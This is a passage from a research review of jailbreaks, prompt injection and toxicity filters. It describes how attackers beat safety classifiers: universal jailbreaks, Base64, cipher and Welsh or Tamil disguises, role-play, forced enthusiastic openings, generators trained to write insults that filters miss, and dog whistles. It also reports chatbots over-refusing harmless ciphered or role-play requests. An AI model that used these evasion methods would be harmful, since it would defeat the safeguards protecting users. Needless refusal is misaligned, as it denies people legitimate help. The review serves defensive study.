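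*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of human attacks on less restrictive filters, now tested with eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk break" if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and as a universal jailbreak if it did so for all eight.

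| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Universal jailbreaks in the paid programme | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for message and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter followed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

People found four universal jailbreaks for the separate filters, which followed the 2025 design and training method, although earlier attempts had found none. The four took an average of 27 hours each, while the 2025 contest had involved thousands of hours, so the much lower refusal rate is probably one reason that people now succeeded.

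Letting the filter read more of the conversation seems to have helped more than finding new attacks to train on. Cunningham and colleagues had the filter for users' messages read the message and the reply together, without special retraining, and breaks per attempt fell by about half. Dinan and colleagues had also improved their filter by letting it read the conversation, but they retrained it as well.

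The zeros in the table do not rule out universal jailbreaks. Experts outside the paid programme found some for the third system, using automated tools and much effort. The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack, but it also faced the fewest attempts. At the rate seen with the separate filters, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with a 32% chance of none (*e*<sup>−1.14</sup>). The fall in high-risk breaks is slightly stronger evidence, because a system no better than the separate filters would have had about a 12% chance of producing one or none. These figures assume that the breaks were independent and the attackers equally skilled.

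So the final system may well be the strongest, but the contest alone can't show that. It had few breaks and very few refusals. In a month of ordinary traffic in December 2025, it would have refused 0.05% of queries, whereas the first version refused 44%. Scientists could be refused more often than average, because the filter's first stage raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than the other filters did.

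Successful attacks also made the chatbot less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two kinds of attack to ordinary science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. This loss would matter to someone who needs reliable instructions, but probably not to someone who wants a chatbot to insult people.

### How much the tests explain

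The results differ most between Anthropic's contest, where nobody fully succeeded, and Nasr and colleagues' competition, where people broke everything. Most of the difference comes from how success was defined. In the competition, people had to beat one task at a time, and a single success by anyone counted as a break. By that standard, participants in Anthropic's 2025 contest also succeeded on all ten questions. Four reports contained answers to the hardest question with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's, and more than 30 contained such answers to the easiest.

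An attack's reported success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. Suppose a jailbreak has a 50% chance of getting an answer to each of eight questions, and the answers are independent. It gets at least one answer 99.6% of the time, six or more 14% of the time, and all eight 0.4% of the time. Researchers could report any of these as the success rate of the same attack on the same filter. Real answers are not independent, so the differences would usually be smaller.

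Anthropic's standard suits weapons, where an attacker needs many answers, but not a museum's chatbot, where one insult is already a failure.

The contrast between *AttentionSwitch* and the broken defences comes largely from the attackers. When the searches could respond to the defence, their average success against *AttentionSwitch* rose from about 5% to 15%. Against MetaSecAlign, success rose from 5% in Nasr and colleagues' own static test to 96%. The two increases can't be compared directly because the defences, tasks and search programs all differed. But nobody has reported how *AttentionSwitch* performs against attackers as strong as the ones MetaSecAlign faced, and its 96% rejection rate doesn't show this.

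Training R2D2 against one search method left a large gap in its defenses that only testing with a different method could reveal. Test design can't explain the uneven results, because R2D2 faced the same harmful requests and the same judge under both attacks. TAP also wasn't simply a stronger attack than GCG, since GCG was slightly more successful against Zephyr.

The type of harm probably matters as well. A useful answer about weapons contains dangerous information however the user phrased the question, so a filter that reads the reply can look for it. An attacker may use a prompt injection to make an agent do something ordinary, such as deleting a file, which is wrong only because of who requested it. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful, which made it hard for filters to catch them without also blocking legitimate text. Open insults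 are more like the weapons answers, because the offence is visible in the reply.

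## Implied, coded and translated toxicity

A reply can also insult someone without containing an offensive word. Suppose the museum's developers have trained their chatbot to stop calling visitors idiots. When someone asks about visitors from the next town, it replies, "They're always welcome. We just count the teaspoons afterwards." The reply implies that the townspeople are thieves, but a filter for offensive words would miss it.

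A fix learned from openly offensive text can fail here in three ways. The chatbot may not recognise a request as offensive because the user asks for the joke in Welsh, in a cipher or with a nickname that only locals understand. It may produce implicit toxicity itself, as in the teaspoons example, because its training discouraged certain words more than certain meanings. Or the judge may miss an insult in the reply, so the developers count it as a success for the fix.

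Training data often encourage a filter to react to particular words. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) cites a collection of social media posts in which more than 93% of mentions of Jewish people are labelled toxic. A filter can score well on such data by reacting to the word "Jewish", but it will then block harmless remarks about Jewish people and let through veiled insults that don't name them. Existing filters flagged the sentence "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong". Attackers also learn to avoid the obvious words. The crowdworkers who attacked Dinan and colleagues' filter swore less in each round.

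### Teaching filters with machine-written insinuation

Hartvigsen and colleagues tried to remove these clues by having GPT-3 write the training data. They showed it sample sentences about one of 13 minority groups, either harmless or subtly demeaning, and had it write more like them. This produced 274,186 statements, about 98% of them free of swearwords and slurs. Each group appears in roughly equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements, so the group's name doesn't help tell them apart.

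For about 14,000 of the statements, a method called ALICE steered GPT-3 towards sentences that a toxicity classifier would get wrong. It scored each possible next word as follows:

score = 0.5 log *P*(word | text so far) + 0.5 log *P*(wrong label | text including the word)

The first term keeps the sentence fluent, and the second favours words that mislead the classifier. However, a sentence that is actually harmless also satisfies the second term, and is the easiest way to do so. In a human-checked sample, only 40% of the statements ALICE produced from toxic examples were toxic, compared with 68% of those GPT-3 wrote without ALICE. The researchers still used the intended labels for training, so many of them were wrong.

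They trained two existing classifiers, HateBERT and a version of RoBERTa, on a mixture of statements from ALICE and ordinary GPT-3. The table shows each classifier's AUC before and after this training (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect).

| Test statements | Written by | HateBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, held out | GPT-3 | 0.57 → 0.96 | 0.57 → 0.93 |
| Social Bias Frames | People | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
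| Implicit Hate Corpus | People | 0.60 → 0.67 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| DynaHate | People trying to fool a classifier | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.49 → 0.54 |

Training removed 84% to 91% of the shortfall from a perfect score on statements from the same generator, but only 10% to 36% on statements written by people. The researchers had excluded test statements that closely resembled training ones, so memorised sentences don't explain the difference. The classifiers had probably learned more about GPT-3's insinuations than about insinuation in general. Some of the difference may also arise because the human-written datasets cover other material and use other labelling rules.

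Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, ran a test with a different generator, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave it provocations that people had written for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and told it to give toxic replies without openly toxic words. When asked whether it was awesome that children got to help in factories during the Industrial Revolution, the model answered that the children had learned valuable skills and that nobody had forced them. Perspective API, a Google service that rates text for toxicity, gave this reply a score of 3%.

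Human annotators judged about 57% of GPT-3.5's replies toxic. A classifier trained on ToxiGen labeled 75% of those toxic replies harmless, compared with 34% of the toxic statements in ToxiGen. The type of harm differed as well as the generator, since many of the new replies insulted the user or agreed with something nasty instead of stereotyping a minority. Still, a developer who trained and tested a filter only on ToxiGen would have badly overestimated how well it worked on these replies.

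Wen and colleagues then trained another model, LLaMA-13B, to write replies that were harder to detect. It first imitated GPT-3.5's replies and then learned by reinforcement learning from this reward:

reward = *R* − α*P*(toxic) − β*D*

*R* comes from a model that scores implied toxicity higher than both open toxicity and harmless text. A classifier trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue estimates *P*(toxic), and *D* measures how far the writer has drifted from its starting behaviour. *R* is needed because of the same problem that ALICE had. Without *R*, LLaMA learned to lower *P*(toxic) mostly by writing inoffensive replies, and the share of toxic replies fell from 59% to 21%.

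With the full reward, the classifier used in training missed 90% of LLaMA's toxic replies, up from 64% before reinforcement learning. The other four classifiers in the test also missed more, although LLaMA had never trained against them. A general language model acting as a classifier missed the fewest, but its miss rate still rose from 58% to 63%.

For the repair, the researchers added 4,000 human-labelled replies, half from GPT-3.5 and half from LLaMA, to the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. The table gives the share of toxic replies that each classifier caught.

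| Training data | Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | GPT-3.5 replies | LLaMA replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 44.7% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 75.2% | 35.9% | 9.8% |
| The same, plus GPT-3.5 replies | 76.3% | 80.1% | 71.6% |
| The same, plus GPT-3.5 and LLaMA replies | 78.2% | 82.3% | 78.7% |

Examples from GPT-3.5 alone produced about 90% of the improvement on LLaMA's replies. This transfer is much better than ToxiGen's, but the two generators are closely related because LLaMA had learned this style from GPT-3.5. The starting figure of 9.8% is also unusually low because LLaMA had been trained to evade that classifier. Nobody trained a new attacker against the repaired classifier, and the comparison doesn't include false alarms.

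### Judging the chatbot's own insinuations

A classifier's blind spots affect experiments on chatbots too. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated earlier work on DExperts, which steers a model's choice of words with two smaller models, one trained on toxic text and one on harmless text. An automatic judge rated the replies safe for 100% of ordinary toxic prompts and 98.5% of prompts from ToxiGen. The small gap may mean that DExperts works well on implied toxicity, but it could also appear if the judge missed most of the implied toxicity in the replies.

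*IF-GUIDE* (2025) used a judge trained on ToxiGen because its usual judge, Detoxify, had learned mostly from open toxicity. Without a fix, Pythia-1B, a small language model, had an implied toxicity probability of 0.56 under the new judge. A word filter lowered this to 0.46. Filtering by toxicity score lowered it to 0.41, as did preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two replies. The paper's own method, which traces toxic output back to the training text that contributed to it, lowered it to 0.23.

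Simple filtering therefore removed some implied toxicity, but less than half as much as the best method. The judge in this test was better suited to the task than Detoxify, but it was the same kind of classifier that missed three-quarters of GPT-3.5's toxic replies. Pythia-1B's insinuations may be cruder and easier to detect than GPT-3.5's, but a fix could also have changed them into forms this judge doesn't detect.

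Wen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to label training replies for their attacker because it detected 69% of its own toxic replies, more than most dedicated classifiers did. When they checked the labels by hand, they found that nearly 30% of the replies labelled harmless were implicitly toxic. A developer who used those labels to judge a fix would have counted those toxic replies as successes.

### How far current filters can follow an argument

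Some hostile text has no single phrase that marks it as hostile. For example, "A museum should be a quiet place. Families from the estate are never quiet" states a shared value and a claim about a group. From these, the reader can infer that the families spoil the museum, apply the rule that a museum should keep out whatever spoils it, and conclude that the families shouldn't be let in.

In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) built a test from arguments of this kind. They took 4,745 hostile posts, identified the conclusion of each and had a language model supply a value and a claim that would lead a reader to that conclusion. A second version replaced the group's name with a coded reference. A third rewrote the argument as a social media post full of disclaimers and insinuation. They ran 12 classifiers, chatbots and safety filters on every version. The table gives the share each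 system recognised as hateful and the share of a 500-item sample that most human annotators accepted as hostile.

| | Original post | Argument | Coded group name | Insinuating post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 systems | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
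| Human annotators | – | 85.0% | 76.0% | 64.0% |

The last row is needed to interpret the others. In 36% of the posts in the insinuating version, most annotators saw no valid hostile message, so a system that agreed with them perfectly would score only 64%, and the average system scored only a third of that.

Su and colleagues also tested whether a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did better when the missing step was written out. It recognised 23% of the insinuating posts as hateful, and 92% once the researchers added the unstated premise, such as that the group harms the community. They conclude that these models can recognise hostility but fail to reconstruct the reasoning. That is probably part of the explanation, but the added premise is itself openly hostile, so the higher score may mainly show that the model recognises open hostility well.

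The test's main comparison included no harmless posts, so Qwen3Guard's rise to 70.8% on coded group names is hard to interpret. The model may have recognized the codes, or it may tend to flag vague references to groups of people.

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Twitch's moderation tool, AutoMod, did even worse on implied hate. It flagged 6% of the hateful statements from ToxiGen and 7% of those from the Implicit Hate Corpus. It also struggled with less subtle text. In another dataset, it flagged only 19% of the posts that every annotator had called hateful.

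*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested whether filters catch the harmful requests that a chatbot fails to refuse, using requests worded at three levels of bluntness. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the mildest versions and 94% of the bluntest. Among the mildest versions, it flagged 26% of those the chatbot refused and 4% of those the chatbot answered. For 321 of the 344 requests, at least one wording got past Llama Guard 3 and was answered by the chatbot. The best of the four filters let through 153 requests in this way. Loosening the filters' thresholds didn't remove the gap between refused and answered requests.

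These were harmful requests in general, not specifically insults, but the overlap matters for any fix that adds a filter to a trained chatbot. Both the filter and the chatbot seem to rely on blunt wording, so each is less likely to catch what the other misses.

Pictures that are harmless on their own can also be toxic in combination. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) found that most open models and commercial filters missed most toxic combinations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught a relatively large share of them but also flagged more of the safe ones.

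### Words with a second audience

A dog whistle is an expression that means one thing to the general public and something else to an in-group. "Cosmopolitan" usually means worldly, but some antisemites use it to mean Jewish. If challenged, the speaker can claim to have meant the ordinary sense.

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) collected 340 dog whistles, mostly from American politics, and asked GPT-3 what they meant. The prompts varied in whether they defined dog whistles and whether they included the word "secretly" when asking for a term's meaning. The table gives the share of answers that contained the hidden meaning.

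| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

For 80% of the terms, at least one of the 12 prompts got GPT-3 to give the hidden meaning. But a filter that reads ordinary messages isn't told that one of the words is a code, so the 8.5% is probably closer to what it would detect unaided. Training could help a model use information it already has, but it would help less with terms that weren't explained in the model's training data. GPT-3's answers were right 56% of the time for terms from formal politics and 29% for terms from online slang.

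Mendelsohn and colleagues also tested Perspective API with 237 hateful sentence templates from an existing benchmark. They filled the blanks with ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles, which gave 7,665 sentences. The sentences with dog whistles received the lowest toxicity scores, even though the rest of each sentence was openly hateful. Slurs also scored lower on average than ordinary group names. The researchers suggest that Perspective API didn't recognise some slurs as references to people.

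They didn't retrain any system, so their results show how much the tools missed, not how much a fix would recover. A list of known codes would help with those codes, but users abandon a dog whistle once outsiders understand it. For example, a 1988 campaign advertisement for George Bush featured Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of murder. In congressional speeches, very conservative members used Horton's name at first. Soon after critics called the advertisement racist, more liberal members were using the name instead, and it no longer worked as a code. A filter trained on an outdated list of codes might therefore mostly catch people who are discussing dog whistles rather than using them.

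Blocking the words would be worse, since most of them are used more often in their ordinary sense. Travel writers use "cosmopolitan", and "the Federal Reserve" usually means the central bank. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) provides better training material, a large dataset that separates coded uses from ordinary uses of the same words. A filter trained on it has to use the context, so it should block fewer ordinary uses, though someone still has to notice a code before a filter can be trained to catch it.

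### The same request in another form

Ciphers and translation change how a request looks but leave its meaning alone. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, turn this into a requirement. Take a rule that pairs each input *x* with an input *y* of the same meaning and the same harmfulness, such as its Welsh translation. A chatbot's safety generalizes across the rule if, for every pair,

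safe reply to *x* ⇔ safe reply to *y*

A chatbot that complied with every request would also meet this consistency requirement, so the requirement is useful only together with a low failure rate on plain requests. It helps with testing because only the form of the request changes, so any difference between the two success rates must come from the form.

In one experiment, the researchers sent 4,136 harmful instructions to chatbots from 2023 and 2024, either as a single message or split over several. They asked for the answer in a cipher, Welsh or Tamil. Averaged over all models, 21.0% of single-message attacks and 24.1% of split attacks succeeded. The gap was much larger for some models. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, 42% worked only when split and 8% only as a single message. On GPT-4, single messages were more successful in Welsh, where 58% of them worked, compared with 4%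 of split ones.

A second experiment used plain text in three languages. It measured the attack success rate per request, counting a reply as a success if it gave the attacker any help.

| Chatbot | English | Welsh | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 6% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 18% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 0% | 0% |
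| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The Welsh and Tamil figures have standard errors of up to six percentage points, so only the larger differences are reliable. Translation clearly weakened some of these models but not others.

A low attack success rate in a rare language can reflect poor understanding rather than safety. The models understood about 45% of the Welsh and Tamil requests in text form, but only 3% when the words appeared in a picture. Attacks with pictures of Welsh or Tamil text succeeded less often than those with English text, largely because the models didn't understand them. A model that learns better Welsh may become easier to attack in that language unless its refusals also improve.

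The success rates are also uncertain because GPT-4 judged the replies. Even the later GPT-4o missed most unsafe replies in Arabic, a far more common language than Welsh. If GPT-4 similarly missed unsafe replies in Welsh and Tamil, the true success rates in those languages were higher than those in the table.

The measured effect of disguising harmful requests can depend heavily on whether partly harmful replies count. Niloy and Rahaman disguised requests with ciphers, swapped characters, pig Latin or a mixture of languages and sent them to seven small open models. The judge rated 62.3% of the replies as at least partly harmful, compared with 7.7% for plain requests. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0% to 64%. But the judge rated only 7.1% of the replies to disguised requests as fully harmful, and a preliminary check by a person found much less harm than the judge had. The disguises probably did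 elicit more harmful content than plain requests, but the 62.3% figure is not a reliable measure of how much.

Training on each disguise separately looks slow. When Ming and colleagues trained their filter on requests in classical Chinese, it became no better at recognising requests in mathematical symbols. Broomfield and colleagues instead had the chatbot rewrite each incoming message, including any pictures, as a plain English instruction and answer that first. If it refuses, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, the chatbot answers the original message. The chatbot needs no new training, because the rewriting puts the request in a form that its existing safety training covers.

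They tested this on GPT-4o with the two kinds of picture attack that had worked best against it:

| | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| With NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filter | 7% | 42% |
| With rewriting | 6% | 17% |

Rewriting stopped about as many attacks as NeMo and refused far fewer harmless requests, but the attacks predated the defence and nobody tried to mislead the rewriter. The method also depends on the rewriter decoding the message correctly. It can undo a familiar cipher, but a model that doesn't recognise a dog whistle will rewrite only the innocent meaning, leaving the chatbot no reason to refuse.

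Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of the harmless requests in these tests, which were disguised in the same ways as the attacks. The researchers suspect that ciphers appear more often in safety training than in ordinary text, so the model learns to treat a cipher itself as a warning sign.

### Disagreement about what is toxic

Even careful people disagree about which replies are failures when the toxicity is implied. Three annotators rated each of 792 statements from ToxiGen. All three agreed on 55% of the statements, and at least two agreed on 93%. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46. On SoftHateBench, kappa fell from 0.75 for the basic arguments to 0.67 for the insinuating posts.

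Developers usually train and test on the majority's label, which makes a two-to-one decision look as certain as a unanimous one. A fix can therefore score perfectly even though a third of readers find some of the chatbot's replies insulting, or lose points for allowing a remark that a third of readers found harmless. As toxicity gets subtler, such disagreements make up more of the remaining failures, and it makes less sense to push the failure rate to zero.

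The dissenters may also know something the majority doesn't. Whether a joke about teaspoons is funny or insulting depends on whether the reader has heard what people say about that town. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) therefore used labels from members of the groups concerned. Its data consist of 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that some of the people they target have reclaimed. At least five in-group annotators judged whether the slur in each post expressed pride or solidarity, or was derogatory, assuming that the writer also belonged to the group.

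Chance and Chang compared these labels with the decisions of four safety filters and four general-purpose models. None of the eight reliably matched the annotators' labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. The safety filters had no clear advantage over the general-purpose models. The comparison is rough for some systems. For example, a flag from Llama Guard 3 counted as "derogatory" even if it had flagged the post for another reason.

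They also gave the models explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, which changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The missing information is often who is speaking and to whom, and a definition doesn't supply it. A larger set of offensive examples doesn't supply it either. If a developer trains a filter on more posts that contain a slur, and nearly all of them are hostile, the filter will learn to rely on the slur even more.

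Current safety filters still rely partly on vocabulary. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that the verdicts of three current filters correlate with those of a simple word blocklist. Such filters are therefore likely to block people who quote an insult to report it or explain a slur to a student, as well as people who use those words to hurt someone.

Mendelsohn and colleagues note that some dog whistles began as the targeted group's own words, and that people also use coded language to escape censorship or stay safe. A filter that learned to uncover hidden meanings could expose these people too.

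A chatbot developer can partly avoid this drawback by filtering the two sides of a conversation differently. If the museum puts on an exhibition of wartime propaganda, visitors will type its slogans and ask what they meant. The chatbot has to read those messages and explain the codes in them, but it never needs to make the insinuations itself. The developer could therefore filter its replies strictly and visitors' questions more loosely, provided that the reply filter can tell an explanation from an endorsement. The filter's training data would need many examples of both.

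## Why a fix can stay tied to the attacks behind it

When a new attack gets past a fixed chatbot, the developers' next step should depend on why the fix failed. If the chatbot learned to react to particular words, they need training examples with more varied wording. If it can read many kinds of message that it never learned to refuse, they need examples of more kinds. If the weakness lies in how the chatbot represents messages internally, more examples may help little.

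Researchers have proposed at least five explanations. More than one can be true of the same model, but they predict different things about unseen attacks:

| Explanation | Prediction for unseen attacks |
|---|---|
| The fix learned surface marks of the found attacks | Attacks without those marks get through, and harmless messages with them get blocked |
| Safety training covered fewer kinds of input than the model understands | Attacks succeed in any form that the model can read but hasn't learned to refuse |
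| Different attacks work through different internal features | A fix for one method does little against the others |
| Attacks share a mechanism inside the model | A fix aimed at that mechanism also stops methods absent from its training |
| The model's internal representations are flawed | Attacks keep working after more safety training, and also work on models with similar representations |

### Reacting to the form of an attack

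A fix that relies on surface features should make two opposite mistakes, missing attacks that lack those features and blocking harmless messages that have them. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic released in 2023, made both. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested it with 32 harmful requests and 28 jailbreaks. Of four popular role-play jailbreaks, three never worked on Claude and the fourth worked on three requests. The best of the four worked on 24 requests with GPT-4, so Anthropic had probably trained Claude to resist role-play. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play, and it answered every harmful request under at least one of the 28 jailbreaks.

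Training can reward this mistake. If every role-play message in the training data is an attack, a chatbot that refuses all role-play makes no errors on that data, so training doesn't push it to consider what the user is asking for. Casper, Schulze and colleagues blame the failures of adversarial training partly on such "shortcut learning" in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). Shortcut learning would also explain why He and Glass's chatbots started to avoid the word "you", and why Ziegler's team suspected that its filter had learned to recognise a style of writing.

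Surface features can't be the whole explanation, though. Ming and colleagues trained their filter on both harmless and harmful messages in classical Chinese, so a message's form no longer indicated whether it was harmful. The fix still didn't carry over to requests in mathematical symbols.

### Understanding more than safety training covers

Language models learn to read many kinds of text before anyone teaches them what to refuse. Safety training uses far less data, and that data is less varied. Wei and colleagues argue that a model can therefore understand and act on inputs that its safety training didn't cover, a problem they call "mismatched generalization".

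A clear example is Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings unreadable to most people. GPT-4's initial training probably included enough Base64 for it to follow encoded instructions, while its safety training probably included few or none of them. It answered one of 32 harmful requests in plain English, but 11 when both the request and the reply were in Base64. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one of the encoded requests, because it couldn't interpret most of them. A more capable model can therefore have weaknesses that a less capable one lacks, unless its safety training expands along with its abilities.

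Combining disguises can take a request further from the safety training than any single disguise does. Three of the techniques in the test worked on none, five and 12 of the 32 requests when tried separately on Claude. Together they worked on 21, including at least four requests on which all three had failed separately. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the same idea, using compound attacks to test whether techniques that fail individually against a model succeed when combined. Developers can't train on every combination, because the number of combinations grows too quickly as techniques are added.

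Wei and colleagues also describe a problem that wider coverage wouldn't remove. Developers train a chatbot to follow instructions and continue text naturally as well as to be safe, and an attacker can make these goals conflict. One jailbreak asks the chatbot to begin its reply with an enthusiastic sentence, which makes a refusal an unnatural continuation. With GPT-4, it worked on seven of the 32 requests. It worked on only two when the requested opening was "Hello!", so the choice of opening mattered. A fix trained on this jailbreak may not help against another that exploits the same conflict.

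Because of "competing objectives" and mismatched generalization, Wei and colleagues call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For instance, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't detect a harmful request written in it.

The explanation is hard to refute, because anyone can say after a successful attack that it fell outside the safety training. OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't published their training data, so Wei and colleagues could confirm their account only indirectly. Broomfield and colleagues' rewriting defence provides better evidence, because it stopped most of the disguised attacks on GPT-4o without retraining. The model could already refuse most of these requests once they were in plain English.

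### Different features or a shared mechanism

Researchers can also look for the cause inside a model. Each of the model's layers represents a message as a long list of numbers called activations. If two jailbreaks change the activations in the same way, a fix for one might work on the other.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found little sign of this. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the prompt alone whether a jailbreak would work. On new prompts from attack methods seen in training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time for every model and more than 80% for three.

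Kirch and colleagues tested the probes on unfamiliar methods by holding out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn. Average accuracy was below 65% for all five models except Ministral 8B, which has had no explicit safety training. For some attacks, the probes did worse than guessing. They conclude that different attack methods exploit different features of a prompt.

The low scores may exaggerate the differences between attacks. Each held-out test seems to have used all 300 requests, regardless of how many had led to a successful attack. A probe could also rank those requests correctly and still score badly because its cut-off suited the attacks it was trained on rather than the held-out one.

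The features identified by the probes do affect refusal, though. When the researchers shifted activations in the direction that their best kind of probe associated with failed jailbreaks, the models complied with 4.8% of undisguised harmful requests instead of 21%. Shifting them the other way raised compliance to 41%. Because the experiment used only undisguised requests, it doesn't show that a probe trained on some attacks could stop others.

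Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the difference that it made to a model's activations:

jailbreak vector = average of (activations with the jailbreak − activations without it)

They then tested jailbreaks that had already worked, subtracting one of these vectors from the model's activations as it wrote its reply. A vector from one type of jailbreak usually stopped the other types too, including the strings of odd characters that GCG produces.

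Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks work by making a request seem less harmful to the model. To test this, they found the direction in which activations differ between harmful and harmless questions, and removed the component along that direction from each jailbreak vector. The table shows how many of the previously successful jailbreaks still worked, averaged over all vectors and jailbreak types.

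| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same, without the harmfulness part | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

Without the harmfulness component, the vectors lost much of their effect in three of the models but almost none in MPT 7B, so some other shared component must have produced the effect there. Even in the first three, the reduced vectors did better than random ones. The jailbreaks that most reduced a request's apparent harmfulness weren't consistently the most successful either, so reducing it probably isn't the only way jailbreaks work.

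One vector might also stop every jailbreak for the simpler reason that subtracting it makes whatever the model is reading seem more harmful. Ball and colleagues made a model refuse harmless questions by adding the harmfulness direction. Subtracting jailbreak vectors also lowered Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by up to 16 percentage points. The experiment shows that a single change can trigger refusal in many situations, but not that every jailbreak works by reversing that change.

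The two sets of results are compatible if different attacks produce the same effect in the model by different means. A role-play and an encoded request, for example, may depend on different features of the prompt, even though both lead the model to treat a harmful request as acceptable. Studying why role-plays succeed might then not help predict which encoded requests will succeed, but a fix that counters the shared effect could stop both. Kirch and colleagues mainly studied what separates successful attempts from failed ones, while Ball and colleagues studied what a jailbreak changes on average.

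The attacks probably have something in common but differ in more than wording. Vectors from one type worked much better on the others than random vectors did, which suggests some overlap. But the probes did worse on unfamiliar methods than they should have if only the wording differed. Kirch and colleagues accept that there may be universal features that their probes can't detect.

### Weaknesses shared between models

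Jailbreaks built for one model often work on others, even models from other companies. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, argue that this happens because the models represent text in similar ways.

One study tested 20 open models with 10,329 adversarial prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a judge scored the replies from 0 to 1 for how fully they provided the harmful help requested. The average score measured how strong a jailbreak was, and the highest score measured whether it could succeed at all.

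To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the most similar activations in each model, and then calculated:

similarity = links found in both models / links found in either model

Two instructions are linked if one is among the other's 100 nearest neighbours. Because the instructions are harmless, the similarity measure shouldn't depend on how the models refuse. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of highly similar models had low transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had high transfer.

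Something else, such as overlapping training data, could make models both similar and weak to the same attacks, so Angell and colleagues made models more similar on purpose. They trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the student's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. With Qwen-2.5 14B as the student and Gemma-2 27B as the teacher, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. After this training, strong jailbreaks against the student worked better on the teacher in all three pairs they tried. New attacks that GCG built against the trained student also worked better on the teacher than attacks built against the original student.

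The student had never seen the teacher respond to a harmful request, so it couldn't have copied the teacher's safety training directly. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in the models' representations, and that safety training's failure to generalize is only part of the problem. If they are right, training on more attacks would not remove that flaw.

The experiment is good evidence that shared representations help jailbreaks spread between models, but it doesn't show that better safety training would fail. The student may have learned to handle unusual inputs more like the teacher, which would make it more useful for finding gaps in the teacher's safety training. Angell and colleagues didn't test whether the jailbreaks still worked after the teacher had broader safety training.

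*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* recommends relying more on separate filters, which developers can inspect and update without retraining the chatbot. But the paper also found that filters often missed the mildly worded requests that chatbots answered. This could be partly because a filter that represents text much as the chatbot does may miss the same requests.

### Training on activations instead of attacks

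If attacks share a mechanism, developers should be able to train against it without knowing what the next attack will look like. Latent adversarial training, a general version of this idea, makes the model's task harder by changing its activations instead of its input.

Suppose *f* is the part of a model that turns an input *x* into activations at some layer, and *g* is the part that turns those activations into an answer. Ordinary adversarial training on a changed input and latent adversarial training differ in where they add the change δ:

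ordinary: *g*(*f*(*x* + δ))

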